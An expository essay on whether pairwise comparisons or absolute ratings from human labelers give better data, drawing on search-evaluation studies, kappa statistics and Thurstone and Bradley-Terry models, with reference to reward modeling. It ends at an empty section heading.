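# Pairwise Comparisons and Absolute Ratings by Human Labelers: The Evidence Before 2017 and Its Part in Reward Modeling

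## What the two labeling formats ask, and what "better" can mean

People who label data for computer systems usually give either absolute ratings or pairwise comparisons. An absolute rating is a score or grade for one item on its own, and a pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better. Search researchers call these graded judgments and preference judgments, and statisticians call them cardinal and ordinal measurements. By 2017, researchers in several fields had tested which format is faster and more consistent, and many of them favored comparisons.

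Suppose someone asks a search engine which foods contain high levels of iron, and it returns two pages. One lists nine kinds of food, from red meat to fortified cereals. The other describes broccolini, a vegetable that contains some iron along with several vitamins, and gives its calories per serving. A labeler who rates sees one page at a time and picks a grade from a fixed scale, such as 0 ("fails to meet") to 4 ("fully meets"), while a labeler who compares sees both pages side by side and picks the better one. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) takes these texts and this scale from a 2019 evaluation of question-answering systems, in which labelers gave both texts the top grade, along with 53 other passages for the same question. Each text passes as an answer when read alone, but reading them together shows that only the first gives a full list.

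A comparison can ask for a strict preference, which forces a choice between the two items, or a weak preference, which also allows a tie. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked workers "Which document is more relevant to the query?" They allowed only A or B as answers for strict preferences, and added the option that the two documents are equivalent for weak ones. Ties are natural in search, since hundreds of pages are unlikely to have hundreds of different degrees of relevance. But with a tie option, the labeler must also decide how large a difference has to be before it counts.

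An inferred preference is an ordering of two items that a researcher derives from their separate ratings. If one page got a 4 and another a 2, the researcher infers that the labeler prefers the first. If both got a 4, the ratings give no order. The 55 top-graded passages about iron form 1,485 such tied pairs. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) assigned a random winner to each tied pair in *Here or There*, a study of trained search assessors, so that they could compare inferred preferences with direct ones.

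An order can be derived from scores but not the reverse, so scores should hold at least as much information as comparisons if both suffer from the same kind of random error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) identifies that assumption as the weak step in the argument for scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, suggest that people who compare two things do not first score each one and then look at which score is higher. If so, asking people directly which is better can be more reliable than inferring the answer from their scores.

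### Where the labels go

Search engineers use human labels to test whether a change improves a search engine. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) describes the standard tool, a test collection, which consists of documents, information needs that can be written as queries, and human judgments of whether each document is relevant to each need. Researchers run a search engine on the queries and score its rankings against the judgments. The labeler has to judge the need behind the query, which can be hard to guess. *Information retrieval system evaluation* gives the example of a user who types "python" and may want a pet snake or a programming language. Two labelers who guess differently will disagree in either format. Search companies use both ratings and side-by-side displays. Google's (2024) guidelines for its raters mainly cover two ratings, one for page quality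 and one for how well a result meets the user's needs. A Google blog post about those guidelines also describes tests in which a rater looks at two whole sets of results, one from the current search engine and one from a proposed version.

Crowdsourcing means getting labels from many strangers who do small paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. It is cheap, but the answers vary a lot in quality, so researchers build checks into the task. Hui and Berberich, for instance, mixed in test questions with known answers and excluded workers who got fewer than 70 percent of them right. They collected at least three answers to every question and took a majority vote, using each worker's accuracy on the test questions to break ties. They paid 10 cents for a batch of eleven ratings and one test question, and 15 cents for eight comparisons and one test question. Workers therefore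 earned the same amount per document read, but each comparison cost twice as much as a rating.

Another use of labels is to train a reward model. In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for that reward. People can recognize a better summary of an article, for example, more easily than they can define what makes it better. So developers show people examples of the system's behavior, collect their judgments, and fit a function, called the reward model, that predicts those judgments. They then train the system to get high scores from the reward model, which can score far more behavior than people could ever look at. Developers can fit the function directly to ratings, or they can fit it to comparisons so that the item labelers chose in each pair tends to get the higher score. One method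 for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their hidden scores.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a reward-modeling paper in which people compared pairs of short video clips. By then the case for comparisons was already familiar in search and crowdsourcing research. How strong was that earlier evidence, and did the designers of reward modeling choose comparisons because of it or for other reasons?

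### Six claims in one

"Comparisons beat ratings" can mean that comparisons take less time per answer or per item ranked, that different labelers agree more, or that each labeler's own answers are more consistent. It can also mean that answers are more often correct, where a correct answer exists, or that the final ranking or model is better. An experiment can support one of these claims without providing evidence about the others.

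Even if one comparison takes less time than one rating, comparing the items in a long list can take more time than rating them. Twelve pages need twelve ratings but form 66 pairs. A researcher can skip many of these pairs if preferences are transitive, which means that a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A good sorting procedure then needs about 30 comparisons, so each comparison would have to take only two-fifths as long as a rating for the two formats to take the same total time. The required speed-up is larger for longer lists, because the number of ratings grows in proportion to n, the number of items, while the number of comparisons in a sort grows in proportion to n log n.

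Which format is faster can also depend on whether reading time is counted, because a labeler must read two pages before a first comparison but only one before a rating. Hui and Berberich timed reading and deciding separately. Their workers decided a little faster on strict comparisons but took longer over the whole task.

Agreement between labelers is how often different people give the same answer, while self-consistency concerns one person's answers. Researchers usually check the self-consistency of comparisons by testing for transitivity. Ratings are always transitive because numbers always fall into an order, so a high rate of transitivity shows that comparisons can safely be sorted, not that they are more consistent than ratings. Ratings can be inconsistent through scale drift, a change over time in what a labeler means by a given score. A researcher can look for drift by showing the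 same item to the same person twice. In crowdsourced data, one worker rarely judges all three pairs among three documents, so transitivity reflects agreement among different people, as Hui and Berberich point out.

Agreement between labelers does not establish accuracy. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) notes that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Measuring accuracy requires a true answer, and many labeling tasks have none. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. Five had true answers: the area of a circle, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, a person's age, the distance between two cities and the pitch of a piano key. The other two, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of image-search results, had none, so the researchers counted how often workers disagreed. They report both quantities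 as "error", but only the figures for the first five tasks measure accuracy.

Search researchers often use agreement with trained assessors as a substitute. This is reasonable, though trained assessors make mistakes too. Hui and Berberich found that the crowd's answers exposed apparent mistakes in the official labels for around 20 documents. For the query "view my internet history", the assessors had rated one page highly relevant and another relevant, but the first was about the history of the internet and the second was a forum question about deleting part of one's browsing history.

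The last claim, about the final ranking or model, matters most for reward modeling, and it does not follow from the others. A strict comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry more than six. Individual scores can therefore be noisier than individual comparisons and still produce the better estimate when a researcher combines many of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons give the better estimate when their error is low enough, and they advise researchers to measure the error of both formats on a small sample first. Whether better labels also train better systems is a separate question. At the end of their paper, Carterette and colleagues called it an open question whether ranking algorithms do better when they learn from direct preferences instead of inferred ones.

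### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two labelers give the same answer. This raw agreement depends heavily on how many options they have. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, shows that two people who choose at random between two equally common categories will agree half the time, and with four categories a quarter of the time. With five grades, they will agree a fifth of the time. Chance agreement rises when one category is much more common than the others. If both people use one of two categories 95 percent of the time, they will agree on 90.5 percent of items by chance.

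Kappa statistics correct for this. They take the agreement beyond chance and divide it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One labels 30 percent of the utterances as statements and the other labels 40 percent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This version, Cohen's kappa, is for two labelers, and Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups.

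The correction makes a large difference when the formats differ. If labelers agree 60 percent of the time, kappa is 0.2 on a strict comparison with both answers equally common, and 0.5 on a scale of five equally common grades.

Kappa does not make the two formats fully comparable. In Hui and Berberich's data, Fleiss' kappa for three-grade ratings rose from 0.170 to 0.269 when they merged "relevant" with "highly relevant", although no worker had changed an answer. Ordinary kappa also penalizes a disagreement between 5 and 4 as much as one between 5 and 1. Artstein and Poesio discuss weighted versions that give partial credit for near misses, but warn that the resulting values are even harder to interpret. Carletta cautions that kappas from different studies are comparable only if the researchers chose comparable units, and a page is a different unit from a pair of pages. Agreement on pairs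 also depends on which pairs the researcher picks, because nearly everyone will agree when one page is excellent and the other is spam.

A small example shows how far the unit alone can move the figures. Two raters score five pages from 1 to 5.

| Page | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

The two raters give the same score to only one of the five pages, page E, and Cohen's kappa for the scores is about 0.05. But their scores imply the same ordering for nine of the ten pairs of pages. Both raters put A above the other four pages, put B and C above D and E, and tie B with C. They differ only on D and E, where Rater 1 puts D ahead and Rater 2 has a tie. Kappa for these orderings is about 0.84, if each page is equally likely to be the first or the second of its pair.

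Rater 2 is one point harsher, except on page E, where the scale has no lower score. The harshness is harmless if someone only needs a ranking, but it matters a great deal if they want to know whether any of the pages is good enough to show to a user. Comparisons alone could not answer that question, because they would look the same if all five pages were excellent or all five were poor.

Nobody in this example made a comparison, so the jump from one match in five to nine in ten comes entirely from counting pairs instead of scores. A researcher who compared the exact-match rate of ratings with the match rate of comparisons would therefore see a large advantage for comparisons even if the format had no effect on anyone's judgment. A fairer test would be to convert the ratings into inferred preferences and check whether direct preferences agree more often than inferred ones on the same pairs.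 Carterette and colleagues made that conversion, and so did Shah and colleagues.

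## Theory: when a comparison should carry less error than a rating

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn judgments such as "this handwriting is better than that one" into numbers. A person who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to measure the distance between them. A 95-to-5 split implies a much larger distance, relative to the variation in that person's impressions, than a 55-to-45 split. Researchers can use this model and the closely related Bradley-Terry model to work out when a direct comparison should be more accurate than an order inferred from two ratings.

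### Two models of a comparison

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that each look at an item gives a person an impression of its quality, and that this impression varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The person prefers whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. He defined the scale so that the impressions of each item follow a normal distribution. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, write μ for an item's typical value, σ for the spread of its impressions and ρ for the correlation between the two impressions in one comparison. The difference between the two impressions then has the variance

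σ_AB² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

and the chance that the person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / σ_AB)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. A researcher uses the formula in reverse, so if people choose A in 84 percent of comparisons, A must lie about one σ_AB above B.

The full law has more unknowns than the data can determine, because every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The last and most popular, Case V, gives every item the same spread and sets the correlations to zero. He wrote the law for one observer who compares each pair many times. To apply it to a group in which everyone judges each pair once, a researcher must also assume that impressions across the group follow a normal distribution. Thurstone thought this assumption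 was safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Each item has a positive "worth" π, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined worth:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ_A − μ_B))), where μ = log π

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the idea to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on chess results. The 2017 reward-modeling paper also used this idea. The two models give very similar results in practice, so the choice between them rarely matters.

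Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted worths of versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, respectively. Version 2 should therefore beat version 1 in 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or 83 percent, of comparisons, and tasters chose it in 112 out of 140, or 80 percent. The model also predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62 percent of the time, which is possible because tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2.

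These predictions rely on the assumption that one number per item is enough. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his data from food and consumer testing. When it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. The basic model also treats all answers as independent, which is doubtful when one person gives many of them. Cattelan (2012) reviews versions that allow for dependence and others that accept graded answers instead of a plain choice.

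### Do people judge things on their own?

Neither model implies that comparisons carry less error than ratings. In Case V, the difference between two impressions has variance 2σ². If labelers simply reported their impressions as ratings, the difference between two ratings would have the same variance, and a preference inferred from the ratings would be right exactly as often as one stated directly. Comparisons can do better only if ratings pick up extra error or if the two impressions in a comparison share some error that cancels.

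Psychologists have found extra error of this kind in a task called absolute identification. A participant hears one tone at a time from a set of, say, ten, and has to name its position in the set. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews decades of results in which people did this badly, even though they could easily tell neighboring tones apart. In one cited experiment, people distinguished two neighboring tones almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but did much worse on the same two tones within a larger set. Another experiment doubled the spacing between the tones and accuracy hardly changed, so poor hearing does not explain the errors.

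Answers in these tasks also depend on what came before. People place a tone too close to the one they have just heard, and slightly too far from the tones before that. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects like these. In their own experiment, people who heard sets of ten tones were more than 98 percent correct when a tone repeated the previous one. They propose that people keep no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes and instead judge each tone against the last one. For example, a participant who has just learned that the last tone was number 4 and hears the next as two steps higher answers 6.

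Brown, Marley and Lacouture disputed this explanation in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), partly because they had found that accuracy rises after a large jump between tones. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model predicts the rise, but conceded that it underestimates the size. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also count against the explanation. Whoever is right about memory, the case for comparisons depends only on recent items affecting ratings, which nobody in this dispute denies. Stewart, Brown and Chater found in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* that the effect also appears when people sort items into categories, a task closer to grading.

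These experiments make it plausible that labelers' ratings of documents depend on context, but they don't show how large the effect is. Web pages differ from one another in many properties, while tones differ in one physical property. A reader also has some context for judging a single page, because they can check it against the question it should answer.

### Which errors a comparison removes

A rating can differ from an item's true quality because the labeler is generally harsh or generous, has drifted in their standards since the session began, or is reacting to a recent item. Ratings also contain some random error.

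General harshness, the best-known problem with ratings, can put two items in the wrong order when different people rate them. Suppose page A deserves a 4 and page B a 3.5. If a labeler who marks a point too low gives A a 3, and an accurate labeler gives B a 3.5, the inferred order is wrong. A comparison avoids this error because one person sees both pages. But harshness can't explain why direct preferences would beat preferences inferred from one person's ratings, since taking a point off both items leaves the difference between them the same.

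There are other ways to avoid the error that arises when labelers use a rating scale differently. The same people can rate every item, or a researcher can standardize the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's spread. *Scaling of Ratings* (Brown, 1990) describes standardization as one of several such methods. It works well if everyone rates a similar mix of items. If one labeler gets a batch of bad pages and accurately rates them low, standardizing would wrongly raise those ratings, as if the labeler had been harsh.

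Scale drift affects even a single labeler. Someone who rates A at the start of a session and B two hundred pages later may have become stricter in between, and subtracting the ratings no longer removes the error. Thurstone observed that a person in a generous mood who compares two specimens sees both as a little better than usual, so the correlation ρ between the two errors is positive. With equal spreads, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is half as large at ρ = 0.5 as at ρ = 0. But two ratings made one right after the other share the mood as well. Part of the apparent advantage of comparisons therefore comes from judging two items at the same time, and a labeler who rates two pages side by side would get some of it too.

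Anchoring is the tendency to judge later items by an early reference point, such as the first page of a session. An anchor that raises or lowers both items in a pair equally cancels out when they are compared. But comparisons have their own context effects. A good item can make the one beside it look worse, and this contrast makes ρ, the correlation between their perceived values, negative and increases the variance of the difference. Thurstone expected the effect to be slight for complex things like handwriting, so he thought it safe to set ρ to zero for them. The item shown first may also have an advantage. Tsukida and Gupta assume that order has no effect, while Bradley cites a 1952 method by Scheffé that allows for it.

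Coarse scales lose information through ties. If the true qualities of two pages differ by a third of a grade, even a perfectly consistent labeler will give them the same grade about two times in three, because a boundary between grades usually won't fall between them. Tsukida and Gupta point out another problem, which is that a labeler who has already given a 10 has no higher grade for something better. A strict comparison still produces an order in both situations. A finer scale would also separate the two pages in the first situation, provided that labelers can use the extra grades consistently.

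Comparisons do not remove real differences in taste between judges. Bradley describes two judges who compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets, with five comparisons per pair of diets. The first judge chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. A statistical test for disagreement shows that the judges' preferences differed, but their combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 for the three diets make it look as if they mildly agreed that the diets hardly differ.

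### Why scores do not contain the comparison

The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to support the argument that scores hold at least as much information as comparisons. Under this theorem, no calculation on a set of data can add information about the hidden quality that produced them.

The theorem applies to inferred preferences because a researcher calculates them from the ratings. It doesn't apply to direct preferences, which come from asking the labeler a different question and can carry less noise. For example, a two-pan balance that responds to a single gram is much better at finding the heavier of two apples than a bathroom scale that is randomly off by half a kilogram, even though the balance shows only which side is heavier.

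The argument therefore fails as a general proof, but it does show that a researcher who already has ratings gains no information by turning them into preferences and discarding the scores. Direct comparisons can be better only if they are less noisy, and we can use the models to work out how much less noisy they must be.

### The break-even points

Let D be the true difference in quality between two items. Let s_c be the standard deviation of the noise in one rating and s_o the standard deviation of the noise in one comparison, both on the same scale as D. Assume that all noise is normally distributed and that the two ratings are independent.

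The difference between two ratings then has standard deviation √2·s_c, so the ratings put the items in the right order with probability

Φ(D / (√2·s_c))

while a direct comparison is right with probability

Φ(D / s_o)

With D = 1, s_c = 1.5 and s_o = 1, two ratings order the items correctly with probability about 0.68, and one comparison does so with probability about 0.84. In general, one comparison is more reliable than two ratings whenever s_o is below √2·s_c (about 1.41·s_c). A comparison can therefore be noisier than a single rating and still order the items more reliably, because a preference inferred from ratings combines the noise of two ratings.

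This is too generous to comparisons if many labelers judge the same items and a researcher combines their answers. Two ratings also show how far apart the items seem, and averaging makes use of that. Suppose m people compare two nearly equal items. The share who choose A has variance p(1 − p)/m, which is 1/(4m) when p is close to one half. To turn an error in that share into an error in D, divide by the rate at which p changes with D, which is 1/(s_o·√(2π)) at this point. The estimate of D then has variance

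π·s_o² / (2m), or about 1.57·s_o²/m

If m people rate both items instead, the difference between the average ratings has variance 2·s_c²/m. Comparisons give the better estimate only if 1.57·s_o² is less than 2·s_c², that is, if s_o is below about 1.13·s_c.

Between 1.13 and 1.41, which format is more accurate depends on how many people judge. One comparison is more likely to be right than one pair of ratings, but the average of many ratings will order two close items better than a majority vote over as many comparisons. An experiment that only counts errors in single answers could therefore favor comparisons even though ratings do better once the answers are pooled.

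These thresholds also show how large the errors described in the previous part must be for comparisons to be more accurate. If a rating purely reports an impression and the two impressions in a comparison are independent, s_o is 1.41·s_c. The formats then tie on single answers, and ratings are more accurate after pooling. For s_o to fall below 1.13·s_c, the two impressions need a correlation above about 0.36. If they are uncorrelated, labelers must instead add noise when they turn an impression into a number, with a variance at least 57 percent of that of the impression itself. Neither requirement seems unreasonable, but neither is sure to hold for a given task.

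The threshold after pooling also rises as comparisons get faster relative to ratings. If labelers can make k comparisons in the time they need for two ratings, the threshold is 1.13·√k·s_c, or 1.60·s_c when k = 2.

### Distant items and the missing zero

The 1.13 threshold applies to items of nearly equal quality. As the gap in quality grows, people choose the better item almost every time, so we learn less about the size of the gap from their choices. An item that is three noise units better wins 99.87 percent of comparisons, and one that is four units better wins 99.997 percent, so a hundred labelers would probably be unanimous in both cases. Ratings don't have this problem as long as the items aren't near the ends of the scale, because the noise in ratings stays the same however far apart the items are.

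The table below extends the calculation above to larger gaps. Its third column gives the information one comparison provides about the size of the gap, relative to a comparison of nearly equal items.

| Gap between items | Better item wins | Information about the gap | A comparison beats two ratings if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 100% | s_o < 1.13·s_c |
| 1·s_o | 84% | 69% | s_o < 0.94·s_c |
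| 2·s_o | 98% | 21% | s_o < 0.51·s_c |
| 3·s_o | 99.9% | 2% | s_o < 0.17·s_c |

Thurstone warned that observed proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable as measures of distance, and he worked out weights to correct for this. The lower reliability for distant items matters to someone who wants to know whether an item is slightly or vastly better, but not to someone who only wants a ranking, because the order of distant items is obvious anyway.

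Unanimous answers are also a problem for Thurstone's formula. If all twenty labelers choose A, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap. One common fix is to add half a vote to the losing side. Tsukida and Gupta prefer maximum likelihood, which fits all the items at once by finding the scores that make the whole set of answers most probable. A's results against other items then usually keep the estimated gap finite. This method still fails if the items in one group win every comparison with the items in another, a case that Bradley treats separately.

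Comparisons also leave the zero of the scale unknown. Adding ten to every μ leaves every difference, and so every prediction, unchanged. Thurstone set one item's score to zero, and Bradley made the worths add up to one, but these are conventions that give no information about quality. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) treats this as the one problem that all comparative methods share, and offers three solutions, all of which need information beyond the choices themselves.

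In Case V, the unit of measurement is the labelers' own noise, so the same items would appear further apart if the labelers became more careful.

### Many items

Shah and colleagues proved that comparisons do not lose accuracy relative to ratings as the number of items, d, grows, even though a long list has far more pairs than items.

Their Theorem 1 is about minimax risk, which is the error of the best possible method of estimation in the worst case it could face. They measure error as the average squared distance between the estimated and true scores, per item. Labelers give n answers in total, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs, and n must be large enough for this. The true scores average zero and lie between −B and B, and the researcher knows both B and s_o. For ratings, the minimax risk is

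d·s_c² / n

For comparisons under Case V, it lies between two limits:

0.0008·q·d·s_o² / n and (5/q²)·d·s_o² / n

where q = Φ(2B/s_o)·(1 − Φ(2B/s_o)). This q is at most 1/4, and it shrinks as the possible gaps between items grow relative to the noise.

In both formats, doubling the number of answers, n, halves the error, and doubling the number of items, d, doubles it. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on the size of the project. The error from comparisons scales as well as the error from ratings because each comparison involves two items. An item gets n/d of the n ratings, but it takes part in 2n/d of the n comparisons.

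The theorem's constants are so loose that it rarely shows which method to use in practice. Even when q is at its maximum of 1/4, the lower limit has a factor of 0.0002 and the upper limit a factor of 80. The theorem then guarantees that comparisons are better only if s_o is below about a ninth of s_c, and that ratings are better only if s_o is more than 70 times s_c. When B equals s_o, the first threshold drops to about a hundredth of s_c. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* leaves the exact boundary to future work and acknowledges that the theory would need tighter constants to cover its own Mechanical Turk results.

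The calculation from the previous part closes much of this gap for items of nearly equal quality. With a long list and many answers, the error per item under comparisons approaches (π/4)·d·s_o²/n, where π/4 is about 0.79. Comparisons have less error than an equal number of ratings if this is below d·s_c²/n, which again requires s_o to be below about 1.13·s_c. As before, the threshold falls when the items are further apart.

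The theorem needs the range B. If the gaps could be arbitrarily large, the worst-case error of comparisons would be infinite, because no finite number of unanimous answers can set an upper limit on the size of a gap.

The theorem assumes that labelers compare every pair. Thurstone, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, called the full method of paired comparison one of the most laborious in experimental psychology, since twenty items need 190 judgments for a single round. A researcher can leave out most of the pairs, but the remaining ones must link all the items. If labelers compare some items only with each other and the rest only with each other, the researcher can't tell how items in one group compare with items in the other.

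The error depends heavily on which pairs labelers compare. Suppose there are twenty nearly equal items and a fixed number of comparisons, and labelers compare each item only with the next in a chain. The estimated difference between the first item and the last is then the sum of nineteen estimated gaps, each with its own error. Its variance is nineteen times as large as it would be if labelers had spread the same number of comparisons evenly over all 190 pairs. A design with two tightly connected groups and a single link between them is also poor, because every estimated difference between an item in one group and an item in the other depends on that link.

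Labelers don't have to compare every pair of items to produce good estimates. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that the error grows no faster than it does with all pairs if labelers compare every item with one fixed reference item, or if they use a well-mixed network in which each item is compared with only a few others. In the example with twenty items, using a single reference item doubles the variance of the difference between any two of the others, relative to comparing all pairs. The reference also has to be close in quality to the rest, or most of the comparisons will have an obvious answer and reveal little about the size of the gaps.

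## Experiments with trained search assessors

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both assume that one number per item is enough to predict which item people will choose. Rorvig (1990), in *The simple scalability of documents*, tested a general form of this assumption on document abstracts. Under simple scalability, each document has a single value, and the chance that people prefer A to B rises with A's value and falls with B's. Preferences must then be transitive. If people prefer A to B half the time, A and B must also do equally well against any third document (substitutability). And if A beats C more often than B does, A must also beat D more often than B does (independence).

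Rorvig concluded that the theory applies to documents "with some reservations". He proposed test collections that scale documents by preference and not merely by relevance, because these could detect smaller changes in a search engine. Clarke and colleagues point out that he also expected such a collection to cost far more than existing ones. His test supports turning preferences into a scale, but it doesn't show that assessors give preferences faster or more consistently than grades. Carterette and colleagues could find no follow-up study on that question, and in 2008 they published what they believed was the first.

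### The Microsoft experiment

The six assessors were Microsoft employees with backgrounds in information retrieval or related fields, and all had judged web pages before. The researchers took 51 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine. Most were vague, such as "binghamton" or "andie mcdowell". For each query they saved images of the top five pages from Yahoo, Google and Microsoft's Live Search, which gave 5 to 15 different pages per query, with an average of 11.9.

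Two assessors judged each query in each of three formats, and no assessor saw the same query twice. In the first format, assessors rated each page as Bad, Fair, Good, Excellent or Perfect. In the second, they saw two pages side by side and had to choose one. The third added buttons for "definitely" preferring a page. Neither comparison format allowed a tie, but assessors could mark a page as Bad, after which it never appeared again for that query.

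The table gives the median times, with agreement rates and kappas that follow from the published counts.

| Judgments | Agreement | Kappa | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same grade | 43% | 0.24 | 6.33 s |
| Preferences inferred from ratings | 64% | 0.37 | – |
| Direct preferences | 74% | 0.55 | 2.87 s |
| Direct preferences with "definitely", strengths merged | 71% | 0.49 | 3.15 s |

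Most of the difference between the first and third rows comes from counting pairs instead of grades, as in the earlier example with five pages. The gap between direct and inferred preferences is only about ten points.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence is weaker than the reported test suggests (χ² = 143). The symmetry of the counts implies that the researchers entered each pair twice, once from each assessor's side. Halving the counts would still leave a χ² of about 72. More seriously, the test treats all pairs as independent, when thousands of them came from only 51 queries and six people.

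The "definitely" buttons added little. Assessors used them in about 8 percent of judgments. When one assessor definitely preferred a page, the other chose the same page 84 percent of the time, with or without "definitely", but definitely preferred it only 19 percent of the time. Use of the buttons therefore gave some information about how obvious a choice was, but the assessors had no shared idea of when to use them.

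All six assessors were faster at comparing than at rating, by 35 to 67 percent. Some of that speed could come from familiarity, because an assessor who compares a page several times doesn't have to read it in full each time. The researchers therefore looked separately at judgments in which a page appeared for the first time. The median was 3.89 seconds for a plain preference and 6.33 seconds for a rating. Later papers often quote a time saving of 40 percent, which fits these first-view figures (39 percent) and not the overall medians (55 percent). With the "definitely" buttons, the first-view median was 5.40 seconds, a saving of only 15 percent, so even a small addition to the question can remove much of the advantage.

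The assessors' own preferences were also transitive more than 99 percent of the time on average, and at least 98 percent of the time for every assessor, compared with 50 percent for random choices.

The assessors almost never contradicted themselves, but they still disagreed with each other on a quarter of the pairs. Most of these disagreements seem more likely to have arisen because the assessors wanted different things from the same vague query than because of momentary lapses, which should also have produced many more contradictions within each person's answers.

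### Ties, familiar pages and "Bad" marks

The researchers assigned random winners to tied pairs, which put ratings at a disadvantage because a random choice agrees with an assessor's only half the time. They then varied the assumed agreement on tied pairs. Direct preferences stayed significantly ahead up to about 70 percent, and preferences inferred from ratings were significantly ahead above 80 percent.

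A crossover near 75 percent implies that coin flips affected about two pairs in five. The ratings must have agreed on about 74 percent of the remaining pairs, close to the rate of agreement for direct preferences on all pairs.

Assessors would probably not agree on more than 75 percent of the ties. They reached that level only across all pairs, including the easy ones, and two pages with the same grade are probably harder to separate than most. If they agreed on 65 percent, the advantage of direct preferences would shrink from ten points to about four. Much of the measured advantage therefore comes from asking assessors to order pages that a five-point scale leaves tied.

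The order of presentation also helped comparisons. The page that an assessor preferred stayed on screen for the next pair, so the 3.89 seconds mostly measure the time to read one new page and compare it with a familiar one. This is realistic for someone who judges a dozen results for one query, but it is weak evidence of how long it takes to compare two new items. Keeping the preferred page on screen may also have helped assessors remember their earlier choices and keep their preferences transitive.

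The "Bad" button made the comparison task partly a rating task. Once an assessor had marked a page as Bad, the researchers could fill in its remaining comparisons without asking the assessor. Some of the agreement on direct preferences is therefore agreement that a page is Bad.

All six assessors were also experienced, so the results may not carry over to people who have never judged search results. Their experience could have favored either format.

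We can put the ten-point gap in the terms of the earlier break-even calculation. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard and that each assessor orders a pair correctly with probability p. Two assessors then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 74.5 percent implies that p is 0.85, and agreement of 64.1 percent implies 0.77. Under the normal model, one comparison therefore has about as much noise as one rating (s_o ≈ 0.99·s_c). This is well below the limit of 1.41·s_c for single answers. But it is slightly above the limit of about 0.94·s_c for pooled answers at this gap in quality, so the average of many ratings would do about as well as a vote over the same number of comparisons. Comparisons would then have the advantage because the assessors made 2.2 of them in the time of one rating.

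This conversion is rough. It treats different readings of a query as noise, and it counts the simulated coin flips against the ratings.

### What it costs to judge 15 pages

For a query with 15 pages, multiplying the number of judgments by the median times gives these totals:

| Task | Judgments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every page | 15 | 95 s |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 301 s |
| Sort the pages and discard bad ones | about 40 | 115 s |
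| Find out which of two search engines is better | about 15 | 43 s |

Comparing every pair takes more than three times as long as rating. With sorting and the "Bad" marks, comparing takes no more than 20 seconds longer than rating. It also gives the researcher a full order of the acceptable pages, while a five-point scale leaves many of them tied. Comparing would be faster than rating only if a query with 15 pages needed 33 or fewer comparisons.

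These totals are approximate because medians barely reflect the occasional long judgment. A sorting procedure might also replace both pages between judgments, and the assessors would then lose the benefit of keeping one page on screen.

The last row applies to a narrower task, deciding which of two search engines is better. If both engines rank page A above page B, the assessor's preference between those pages doesn't affect the result. Carterette and colleagues therefore ordered the pairs by how much each was expected to change the difference between the engines, counting any further preferences that would follow by transitivity. They stopped when the engine behind could no longer catch up. This took about as many comparisons as there were pages. Applied to ratings, the same method saved only one or two per query, so comparisons took about half as long as ratings for this purpose. But the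 saving comes from leaving most pairs unjudged, and the researchers warn that training a ranking algorithm may require all the judgments.

### Scoring a search engine with preferences

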